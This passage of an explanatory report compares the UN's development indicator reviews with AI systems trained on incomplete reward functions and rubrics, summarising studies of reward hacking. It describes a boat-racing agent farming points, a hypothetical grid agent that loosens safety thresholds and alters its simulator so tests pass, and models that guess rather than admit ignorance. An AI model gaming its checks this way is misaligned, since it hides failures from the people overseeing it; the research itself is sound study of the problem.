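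The experts can propose minor rewording every year. Larger changes had to wait for two comprehensive reviews, which took effect in 2020 and 2025. In each review, anyone could submit a proposal. The experts screened the proposals, published a shortlist for public comment and sent their final choices to the Commission for approval.

For both reviews, the experts aimed to keep the number of indicators about the same so that countries would not have more to report. They would replace or adjust an indicator that tracked its target badly, but would add one only in exceptional cases, such as when the existing indicators missed a crucial part of a target. Any new indicator needed an agreed method and existing data, which in 2025 had to cover at least 40 per cent of the countries and population concerned.

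The figures come from the 2019 and 2024 editions of the United Nations' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators*.

| | 2020 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals received | 251 | 68 |
| Proposals put out for public comment | 53 | 15 |
| Indicators replaced | 14 | 2 |
| Indicators revised | 8 | 6 |
| Indicators added | 8 | 3 |
| Indicators deleted | 6 | 0 |
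| Total afterwards | 231 | 234 |

The UN Statistical Commission approved the first set of changes to the SDG indicators in March 2020 (IISD, *UN Statistical Commission Adopts 36 Changes to SDG Indicators*, 2020) and has since adopted the second (UN Statistical Commission, 2025).

Some of the changes filled real gaps. The 2025 review added an indicator for whether young children and women eat a varied diet, which partly answers the old complaint that the MDGs treated hunger as a shortage of calories. The 2020 review added one for anaemia in women, according to IISD.

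Other changes made the indicators narrower. The indicator for target 4.6, on literacy and numeracy, used to be the share of people who had reached a set level of skill in each. In 2025 the Commission replaced it with the literacy rate, which is close to what the MDGs used, so the target no longer has a measure of numeracy. The experts presumably did this because few countries test adults, but one of the SDGs' improvements on the MDGs therefore lasted less than ten years. Under Goal 1, the original indicator covered government spending on sectors that particularly benefit "women, the poor and vulnerable groups". The UN statistics division's *SDG Indicator changes (15 October 2018 and onward)* shows that "pro-poor public social spending" replaced it in 2020.

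The UN's claim that every indicator now has an agreed method is also partly a result of these reviews. In 2017, 83 of the 230 indicators had no agreed method. By December 2019, only 20 still lacked one. The experts expected to finish methods for three of those and proposed replacing, revising or deleting the other 17.

Target 11.c fared worst. It calls for helping the least developed countries construct sustainable buildings with local materials. In 2020 the experts dropped its only indicator and could not find another, so the target had none until 2025. The new indicator counts aid and other official funding for urban infrastructure, so a donor could raise the figure by paying for an ordinary road.

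In 2025 the experts also reviewed the indicators with figures for fewer than 30 per cent of countries and recommended keeping them. They say that if the data are still poor in 2030, it may be because countries do not care about these indicators or because the indicators are too hard to compile.

### What might follow in 2030

Formal UN talks on a successor to the SDGs will begin in 2027, when a new Secretary-General takes office, according to SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026). Agreement may be harder to reach than in 2015. SDSN finds that most governments still support the SDGs, but that the United States has moved into "active opposition" to sustainable development and the institutions behind it.

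The expert group wants the next list to be simpler. It says that having 169 targets "risked diluting attention", and that only about 30 per cent of them include a number to reach. It recommends a small core of indicators that every country would report, with separate lists for particular subjects, regions and countries. This is similar to Fukuda-Parr and Yamin's advice to use different tools for different purposes.

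The experts also want statisticians involved from the start, so that governments choose measurable targets. Their own record shows that this could exclude too much. If the negotiators of 2015 had accepted only targets with an agreed method of measurement, they would have rejected the targets behind more than a third of the original indicators. The experts credit the SDGs with making it normal to measure corruption and violence. Statisticians have to do the counting, so they have good reason to notice the problems a vague target causes, but they may underestimate what a strict rule would leave out.

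The UN is also working on ways to measure how a country is doing other than gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. When governments adopted the Pact for the Future in 2024, they asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. The Secretary-General has appointed a high-level group to recommend them. In 2025 the UN Statistical Commission welcomed the work of a separate team of statisticians, who are preparing briefing notes for that group and developing a framework for measuring well-being. The team was due to report to the Commission every year from 2026.

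A few headline measures of well-being could be as memorable as the MDGs without committing governments to numerical targets. But governments can focus on improving an indicator even when it has no target, so a short set could still lead them to neglect what it omits if it became as influential as GDP.

### Comparing the short list with the long one

Comparing the MDGs with the SDGs can't isolate the effect of a longer list, because too much else changed between them. Aid grew quickly in the early MDG years and fell sharply late in the SDG years. The SDG period has also had a pandemic, more wars and record debt in poorer countries. There was also no similar group of countries without either list to compare against.

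The United Nations notes that extreme poverty has fallen much more slowly since 2015 than in the 25 years before. The timing offers limited evidence that the pandemic explains this slowdown better than the addition of 168 other targets does. Poverty fell from nearly 14 per cent in 2015 to roughly 11 per cent in 2019, or about 0.7 percentage points a year, while the long list was already in force. It then jumped in 2020 and had fallen only to 10 per cent by 2026. However, some of the early progress may have been momentum from the MDG years.

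Listing a subject is not enough to get it attention, as target 11.c shows. It is harder to tell whether the SDGs caused any of the neglect now seen among the subjects they list. In the earlier example of a ministry with ten services, listing all ten at equal weight left the budget unchanged. The 2022 review similarly found that governments mostly carried on with their existing priorities. The neglect of inequality and the environment is therefore probably older than the SDGs, and the long list has mostly failed to correct it.

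A better test would compare countries within the SDG period, as Bisbee and colleagues did for schooling under the MDGs. If the list affects spending, governments that care more about international praise should have shifted more money towards the goals they report on and away from the rest. The test would require budget figures for the neglected goals, which many of these countries do not have.

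## What theory predicts for AI trained on an incomplete objective

AI developers also leave things out when they write down what they want. In *reinforcement learning*, they score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that later outputs score higher. The rule that produces the scores, called the reward function, might count how many tests a piece of code passes or predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It might also be a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often weighted, that a second AI model uses to mark each answer. Each of these is a *proxy objective*, the measurable objective an agent gets in place of everything its principal wants.

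### Why reward functions leave things out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

| Why contracts are incomplete | The counterpart in AI |
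|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | The designer does not foresee side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering is costly |
| A court could not observe or verify something | Nobody knows how to make a system learn it |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gaps | The designer expects a third party to fill the gaps |
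| One side gains from hiding information or staying vague | The designer hides information from the system on purpose, or the system acts to keep its current reward |

The third row resembles the rule about agreed statistics that kept governance off the MDG list. In an example of the first row, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle around a few targets collecting points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

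They also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on jobs with several tasks. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for letting other drivers merge. The designer may therefore need to reward speed less than if only speed mattered.

### Omitted attributes fall to their minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out what happens when an agent pursues an incomplete objective for long enough. They describe the state of the world, s, by L attributes that people value, and true value U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 rules out having a lot of everything. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The designer gives the agent a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest. The agent then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible.

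Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof is that otherwise the agent could still improve the score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a listed one, so the process would not have settled.

This agent does worse than the ministry with a budget of 100 because it gives omitted attributes no weight. The ministry gave some weight to the service its list omitted and still spent 20 on it.

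The floor of an omitted attribute may be tolerable, so reaching it isn't necessarily a disaster. The second theorem covers when the loss has no limit. It requires that, for any level of value, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, the set of feasible states with value of at least u is compact for every u.) Under that condition, the agent will end up below any given level of value if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without the condition, an agent can pursue at least one incomplete proxy forever while true value keeps returning to a fixed level.

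The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Suppose the agent repeatedly swaps one point of an omitted attribute for one point of a listed one. The first point gained is worth ½ to people, the next ¼, and so on. The first point lost costs them 1, the next 2, then 4. After three swaps, people have gained 0.875 and lost 7. After ten, they have gained just under 1 and lost 1,023, while the agent's score is still rising.

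### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content on a social network. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. In the numbers below, every attribute is zero or above, because squaring a negative number would make a worse outcome use up more attention.

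Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose to reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, then raises the two rewarded attributes together. The last two columns show what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *sensitivity*, the extra value from a little more of an attribute divided by the extra resources it takes. Here it is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level.

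| Revenue, engagement (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | Score | True value | Sensitivity, rewarded pair | Sensitivity, omitted pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 0.07 | no limit |

True value rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.14, below where it started. Pursuing the incomplete objective helps for the first half of the process because the system began with too little revenue and engagement. The loss is steepest at the end, where raising the score by the last 1 per cent, from 14 to 14.14, lowers true value by almost 2 points.

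### Holding things fixed, or changing the list

One remedy is to forbid the agent to change any omitted attribute, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. In the example, though, this leaves the agent with nothing to do. Keeping diversity and well-being at 7 each uses 98 of the 100 units, and the other two are already split between revenue and engagement in the best way, so value stays at 16. The remedy is also hard to put into practice, because a developer who could name everything the agent must not change would already have most of a complete list of what matters.

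The other remedy is to keep updating the list so that it always names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that currently add the most value per unit of resource. At the start these are revenue and engagement. All four attributes have equal sensitivity once the system reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), and the designers should stop there. If the system has pushed revenue and engagement to 6, they should reward diversity and well-being instead, and value will rise from 19.48 back to 20. If nobody checks until revenue and engagement reach 7, the whole gain will already be lost.

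The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent moves slowly enough to stay, between reviews, within the region where its score and true value still rise together. The UN made one large revision to the MDG targets in fourteen years, so its revisions could not have kept up with anything that moved faster than that.

The theory also assumes that the agent is efficient, taking from omitted attributes only what it needs for listed ones. Otherwise it might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. Finally, the theory assumes that the person revising the list can see how every attribute is doing, including those missing from the reward.

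Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that only the two remedies together are sure to reach the best possible state. The designers reward the most and least sensitive attributes and hold the others fixed. In the example, the designers might start with revenue and diversity, whose squares total 50. The agent moves both to 5, raising value to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being raises it to 20.

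### Rewarding the means, and rewarding only results

Rewarding an AI for something people want can still go wrong if they want it only as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that AI systems often learn rewards from people's choices, which reflect both what people want for its own sake and what they want as a means. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy.

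The paper's example has three states, and the numbers here are chosen to fit it. The agent starts in an ordinary state worth 0 points, and each attempt to leave has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a preparatory step worth -1. From there, the next move can reach a goal worth 100, after which the agent returns to the ordinary state. Pursuing the goal earns an average of about 0.97 points per move. If the reward function instead gives the preparatory step 5 points because people like to see it, staying there scores 5 points per move, while continuing to the goal averages about 1.03. The agent therefore stays at the preparatory step and actually loses 1 point per move, the worst result available.

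Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. They expect the same wherever the goal can't be reached often and the step towards it is easy to repeat but unrewarding in itself. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with learned rewards climbed a ladder towards a key and then stayed on the top rung. A hypothetical AI therapist might keep getting a patient who washes their hands obsessively to wait a minute before washing, and never build up to the longer waits that would cure the patient and end the therapy.

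This closely resembles narrowing under the MDGs, where enrolment was only a means to learning. The general claim about AI is less well supported, because the theorem covers only the three-state example.

Rewarding only final results avoids this mistake but creates another risk. A developer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the agent might then use methods the developer would never have allowed. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The developer can fix this once somebody notices it, but can't list every such failure in advance.

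According to Marklund and colleagues, a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information. Here p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about a particular outcome if it tries, measured for the easiest outcome. D grows with the gap between an acceptable result and what a very capable agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If an acceptable result is worth 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits. That much data fits in half a gigabyte, but collecting it from people as yes-or-no judgments would take 4 billion of them, which is far too many. They think the real requirement is vastly larger, because describing one outcome of a long project might take terabytes.

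The result's weak point is its assumption that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about the others. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argues that the requirement would still be enormous, but it leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. The result also applies only when the developer fixes an objective at the start and a very capable agent then pursues it without limit. It is a good argument against doing that, but a much weaker basis for predicting what happens when developers keep correcting their systems.

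### Five predictions

**Omitted outcomes that compete with listed ones will fall, and omitted outcomes that complement them will rise.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers only competition, because in their setup lowering one attribute always frees resources for another. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI and prove that an agent puts too little effort into qualities its evaluators do not check. They accept that effort on the checked qualities will also improve some unchecked ones. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, a reward for accuracy will improve coherence too. A reward for covering many points, by contrast, will probably make answers less brief. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) also treats the qualities of a model's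 output as linked, so that changing one affects the others. It would count against the theory if changes in omitted outcomes were unrelated to whether they compete with listed ones.

**The harm will grow with optimisation pressure, or how hard training pushes the score up.** The total may improve first, as it did in the example, so a short experiment can find a benefit where a longer one would find harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this pattern in current systems. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but later the model finds outputs that only look good. How bad it gets depends on the errors in the measure. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), pushing the score higher stops helping if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, and does harm if they are more common still. A limited amount of optimisation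 should still help. Marklund and colleagues' 2026 paper includes a proof, under fairly mild conditions, that even a very limited proxy can improve on the starting point if the agent pursues it gently enough.

**Other sources of good behaviour will reduce the neglect.** Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that is rewarded for moving boxes with a person who is paid to do the same job. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't mention vases. The person's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the person walks around it because law and custom supply what the contract omits. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about things a reward might omit, such as vases, before they are trained on any reward, and developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from that starting point.

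Wang and Huang use λ to measure how far the score drives behaviour compared with the principal's real aims. A listed quality gets the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the score and w is its true weight. An omitted quality gets only (1 − λ)w. The table applies this to the ministry with a budget of 100, with r and w both set to 1.

| λ | Listed service | Omitted service | True value |
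|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 14.12 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.95 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

The original example, in which the ministry counted the listed service double, is the row for 0.5. At the bottom of the table, a little outside influence recovers most of the lost value, as the move from 1 to 0.5 shows. But dampening also weakens the reward's good effects, such as those accountability seems to have had on primary schooling under the MDGs.

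**If nobody measures an omitted outcome, developers will discover its neglect late.** Even when an outcome is measured, the data can lag by years, as they did for the MDGs' literacy indicator. AI agents that use many tools may be especially hard to check, according to Wang and Huang, because tools can go wrong in combination. Suppose each tool and each pair of tools needs its own check. Ten tools then need 55 checks, and a hundred need 5,050. An evaluator who can run five checks per tool completes 91 per cent of the checks for ten tools and 10 per cent for a hundred.

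That calculation is pessimistic, because many pairs of tools will hardly interact. A single judge could also mark the whole result, though the judge may miss things or weigh them badly. Wang and Huang instead object that one overall score covers only one dimension of quality. But the principal's true objective in their setup is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would neglect nothing.

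**A model trained on a long list may pursue it selectively.** Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) discusses when maximising a proxy does harm. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit something, when a proxy could also include everything in simplified form. Cross and colleagues therefore study agents that value everything people value but trade those things off at the wrong rates. They prove that such an agent can end up at any state where nothing can improve without something else getting worse, including the one people like least. A restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

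The weights also matter a lot in the four-attribute example. If the designers reward all four attributes but count revenue and engagement double, the system ends at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a value of 18.97. If they give revenue a hundred times the weight of each of the others, value falls to 10.3, which is lower than with the list that omitted two of the four attributes.

Cross and colleagues show that such agents are possible, but don't address how likely training is to produce them. The Sustainable Development Goals provide better evidence of selectivity, since national reports covered the environmental goals least, although governments may simply have kept the priorities they already had. An AI model has fewer earlier priorities to keep, so selective pursuit would more clearly result from the weights, or from some criteria being easier to satisfy than others.

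### How AI models differ from governments

A minister has their own interests, such as staying in office, and has to be persuaded to pursue the goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI system, at least initially, has only the goal its designer gave it. The developer doesn't have to compensate it for effort or risk, and any conflict comes from the gap between the reward and what people want. But a minister can read the list and ignore it, while training changes the AI model itself and forms habits that can last after the scoring stops. Developers usually deploy a model with its parameters frozen, and nobody has established when such a model will behave as if it were still pursuing a reward. The theorems about endless optimisation apply to it only loosely.

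The assumption of fixed resources also fits a budget better than a model, which can get better at two things at once. Suppose the recommendation system had started at (1, 1, 3, 3), which uses only 20 of the 100 units. It could raise revenue and engagement to 6.4 each without lowering diversity or well-being, and value would rise from 8 to 18.8. After that, it could raise revenue and engagement further only by lowering the other two. Omitted skills may therefore hold steady for much of a model's training, and a test at that stage would show no neglect.

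Unlike budgets, skills can also spread from one task to another. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes treating alignment as the question of whether a model that does well on the proxies it was trained on also does well on proxies it has never seen. If it does, training on a short list of targets might also improve behavior that the list omits. Bad habits could spread in the same way, so the omitted behavior could turn out better or worse than the first prediction implies.

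When governments leave something important out of a list of targets, people can complain. Women's health groups objected to the loss of the reproductive health goal before the UN had published the MDGs. A training run includes no one who would object to an omission, so people outside it have to look for what the objective leaves out.

Developers can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each quality of an answer, which helps them find the qualities an AI is likely to neglect. Nobody could measure how much weight a finance ministry gave to each goal in the same way. Wang and Huang suggest dividing the weight each quality has in the agent's behaviour by the weight people would give it, and watching the qualities with the lowest ratios. This requires a good estimate of what people want, and getting one was most of the original difficulty.

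The biggest difference from the MDGs is that developers can train two copies of the same model, one with an item on the list and one without, and compare everything else they can measure. If the item does harm, they can go back to an earlier copy and retrain. Wang and Huang expect AI agents to allow exact tests of economic theories that economists could only test roughly on people. They propose, for example, giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody is scoring. Developers can't rerun a model's effects on the people who have already used it, and these experiments miss any outcome that nobody thought to measure.

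## What AI models neglect when trained on listed criteria

To find out whether training harms an omitted outcome, researchers need a *held-out measure*, which tracks something people value but is not used in the reward. Most training experiments so far use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because researchers can afford to train them several times. The largest commercial models may behave differently.

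A held-out measure can also fall because of *exploitation*, in which a model gets credit for a listed criterion without meeting it. For example, a school exploits the enrolment count if it puts invented children on its register. Checking the register more carefully would catch that school, but not one that enrols real children and neglects an omitted outcome by teaching them badly.

### Correct answers and "I don't know"

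Developers often train models on maths and coding problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, in effect a list with one item. "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 5 per cent chance of guessing correctly therefore averages 0.05 by guessing and 0 by admitting that it is stuck, so the reward favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models this way on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The researchers then tested the models on questions that have no answer. Some were maths problems in which another model had removed or obscured something essential. One gave the time as 2:15 and asked for the "previous angle" of the clock's hands. Others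 were factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

All four models declined far fewer of these questions after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, declined 30 per cent of a set of human-written maths questions before training and 8 per cent afterwards.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the two versions. The last two columns give accuracy on ordinary problems from a 2023 American maths competition.

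| Model | Maths: declined, standard | Maths: declined, with 10% | Factual: declined, standard | Factual: declined, with 10% | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 15% | 12% |

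This more than restored the lost behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had originally declined only 30 per cent of the maths questions. Replacing just 1 per cent of the problems did very little, however, and the smallest model learned to decline only when 30 per cent were replaced.

Shi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal. That is fair for most of their tests, where accuracy changed by 5 points or less, but three of the four models lost 7 to 10 points on the competition problems. There were only 40 of those problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

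After training only on maths, the models also began to decline unanswerable factual questions. All the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical or scientific, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100 per cent on those questions. We therefore can't tell from the tests whether there was a large positive spillover, in which the models learned to recognise unanswerable questions, or whether they just became less likely to state facts.

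### Fewer ways to solve a problem

A reward for correct answers also does not measure how varied a model's attempts are. Variety helps anyone who can run a model many times and check each attempt, because they need only one success. A common measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and a harder one 5 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 27.5 per cent, but its pass@64 is about 98 per cent, because 64 attempts at either problem will nearly always include a success. Then suppose training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Its pass@1 rises to 45 per cent, while its pass@64 falls to 50 per cent.

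*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a much smaller change of this kind in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. That drop could be a single problem, since solving 20 of 30 problems gives 66.7 per cent and solving 19 gives 63.3.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) has better evidence, because it tracks what is lost during training. It compares training a model with sampling the original model the same number of times, and counts how many questions each approach ever solves. The trained model found new solutions more and more slowly and eventually fell behind the original. Its answers also became less varied on questions it had never solved, where no correct answer could have been rewarded, so the habit of settling on one answer had spread beyond the questions where it was rewarded.

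According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), the usual penalty for drifting from a model's starting point does little to protect variety. It penalizes a model for producing answers that the original would rarely have given, but very little for dropping answers that the original did give. The paper proposes a training method that reverses the penalty, which makes the model keep rehearsing its old answers.

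The reversed penalty may help only partly. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) scored the variety of a Qwen model's correct answers. On primary-school maths problems, one score fell from 0.59 before training to 0.46 after training with the reversed penalty. On competition problems, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.56. The paper promotes a rival method, so its comparison may be biased against this one.

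Researchers disagree about what the loss means. *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities a model already has and does not add new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues instead that a fall in the average can hide gains on some problems, and attributes the fall to continued training on problems the model can already solve. In its experiments, training only on problems the model had never solved raised pass@256 above the original model's level on difficult tests. Training on easier problems lowered it, and the easier the problems, the bigger the drop. So the choice of problems largely determines whether variety falls, even with the same reward.

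### Code that passes its tests

Programmers also want code that other people can read and maintain, which automatic tests don't check. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed all of a task's tests 38 per cent of the time. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without substantial further work.

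Four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do a task from scratch.

Exploiting the tests can't explain this gap, because the model never saw them and METR checked that it had not written code to suit them. METR also excluded runs in which the model had found the human solution online. Attempts that failed the tests had most of these faults about as often as those that passed, so working code wasn't noticeably better or worse in other respects. This comparison is very rough because only four attempts passed.

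The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is larger and uses better judges. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, along with human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68 per cent of the human changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

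Code quality nevertheless improved across some of the models, and it was the main advance from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' approval, which would mean that quality was neglected relative to passing tests. But that estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points. When the comparison includes only the best models of their time, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points and the standard error is even larger.

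METR tested finished products, so neither study shows that training on tests caused the faults. It is reasonable to suspect that it did, because *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for passing every test as a "standard recipe" for training coding agents. METR also thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, which would mean the models can write better code but don't by default.

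*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 124 studies on improving AI-written code, includes a comparison of models trained with different rewards. When a model was rewarded only for correctness, 36.6 per cent of its correct programs were slow, compared with 15.0 per cent when speed was rewarded too. This shows that listing speed as a criterion helps, but we would also need the figure from before training to show that the correctness reward made programs slower.

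The review also describes models rewarded only for the quality that other developers omit. Models trained on code quality alone wrote empty programs or comments, which contain nothing to criticise. Models trained on security alone learned to generate no code, because "generating no code is always 'secure'", in the words of one reviewed study. This both exploits the security measure and neglects working code.

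Some developers have started to measure more than whether code passes tests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark of 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers helped write. Cognition sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the graders check whether a change works, whether it breaks anything else, whether its style is clean and whether it follows the project's conventions.

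### How a rubric becomes a reward

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer to check against. Developers can instead score each answer against a rubric, the closest AI equivalent of a list of development targets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual method.

A language model reads a question and a good reference answer and writes a list of criteria, averaging between seven and eight per question. It gives each criterion one of four labels, which the researchers weighted: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall to avoid (0.9). A second model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

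One example is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and a safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that gives the formula and the dose and avoids the pitfall, but explains nothing, scores 2.9, or 55 per cent. An answer that meets all seven criteria scores 100 per cent, even if it is four pages long and makes a false claim about another drug.

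During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An answer's length and stray errors affect training only if they affect its score.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. This worked slightly better than adding up marks for each criterion, perhaps because the judge could then consider things the rubric leaves out.

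They also varied which criteria the rubric contained, and tested the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria | 37.2% |
| All criteria except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |

Training on the longer rubric scored 2.3 points higher on HealthBench than training on the short one. This modestly supports using a longer list, though HealthBench may favour longer lists because it is itself a long list of criteria. The importance labels didn't help. Removing the pitfalls didn't change the overall score, but that score could hide an increase in the errors the pitfalls described.

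### What medical and science rubrics left out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the most informative experiment on omitted outcomes. They trained a Qwen model on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge and one with a strong judge, which made fewer mistakes applying the rubric. Three leading commercial models then compared answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it, rating several qualities from 1 to 7.

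After medical training with the strong judge, the three models preferred the trained version on 86 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but the original on 78 per cent when they did not. The table gives their ratings without the rubric, first for questions like those in training and then for HealthBench.

| Quality | Training-type questions, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
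|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90 per cent of their weight, and criteria against errors or unwanted content 9 per cent. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. Answers to questions of the type used in training grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

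The fall in factual correctness is harder to interpret, because the ratings were based on the number of false claims rather than their share. An answer with one or two errors got about 5, and one with three or four got about 3. If a model made 10 claims with one false before training, and 30 claims with three false afterward, its rating would drop from 5 to 3, though the share of false claims would still be a tenth. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found that meeting more of the criteria that reward content was associated with more false claims, but not with a higher share of them. The model may therefore have become no less accurate per claim, though a patient would still read more errors.

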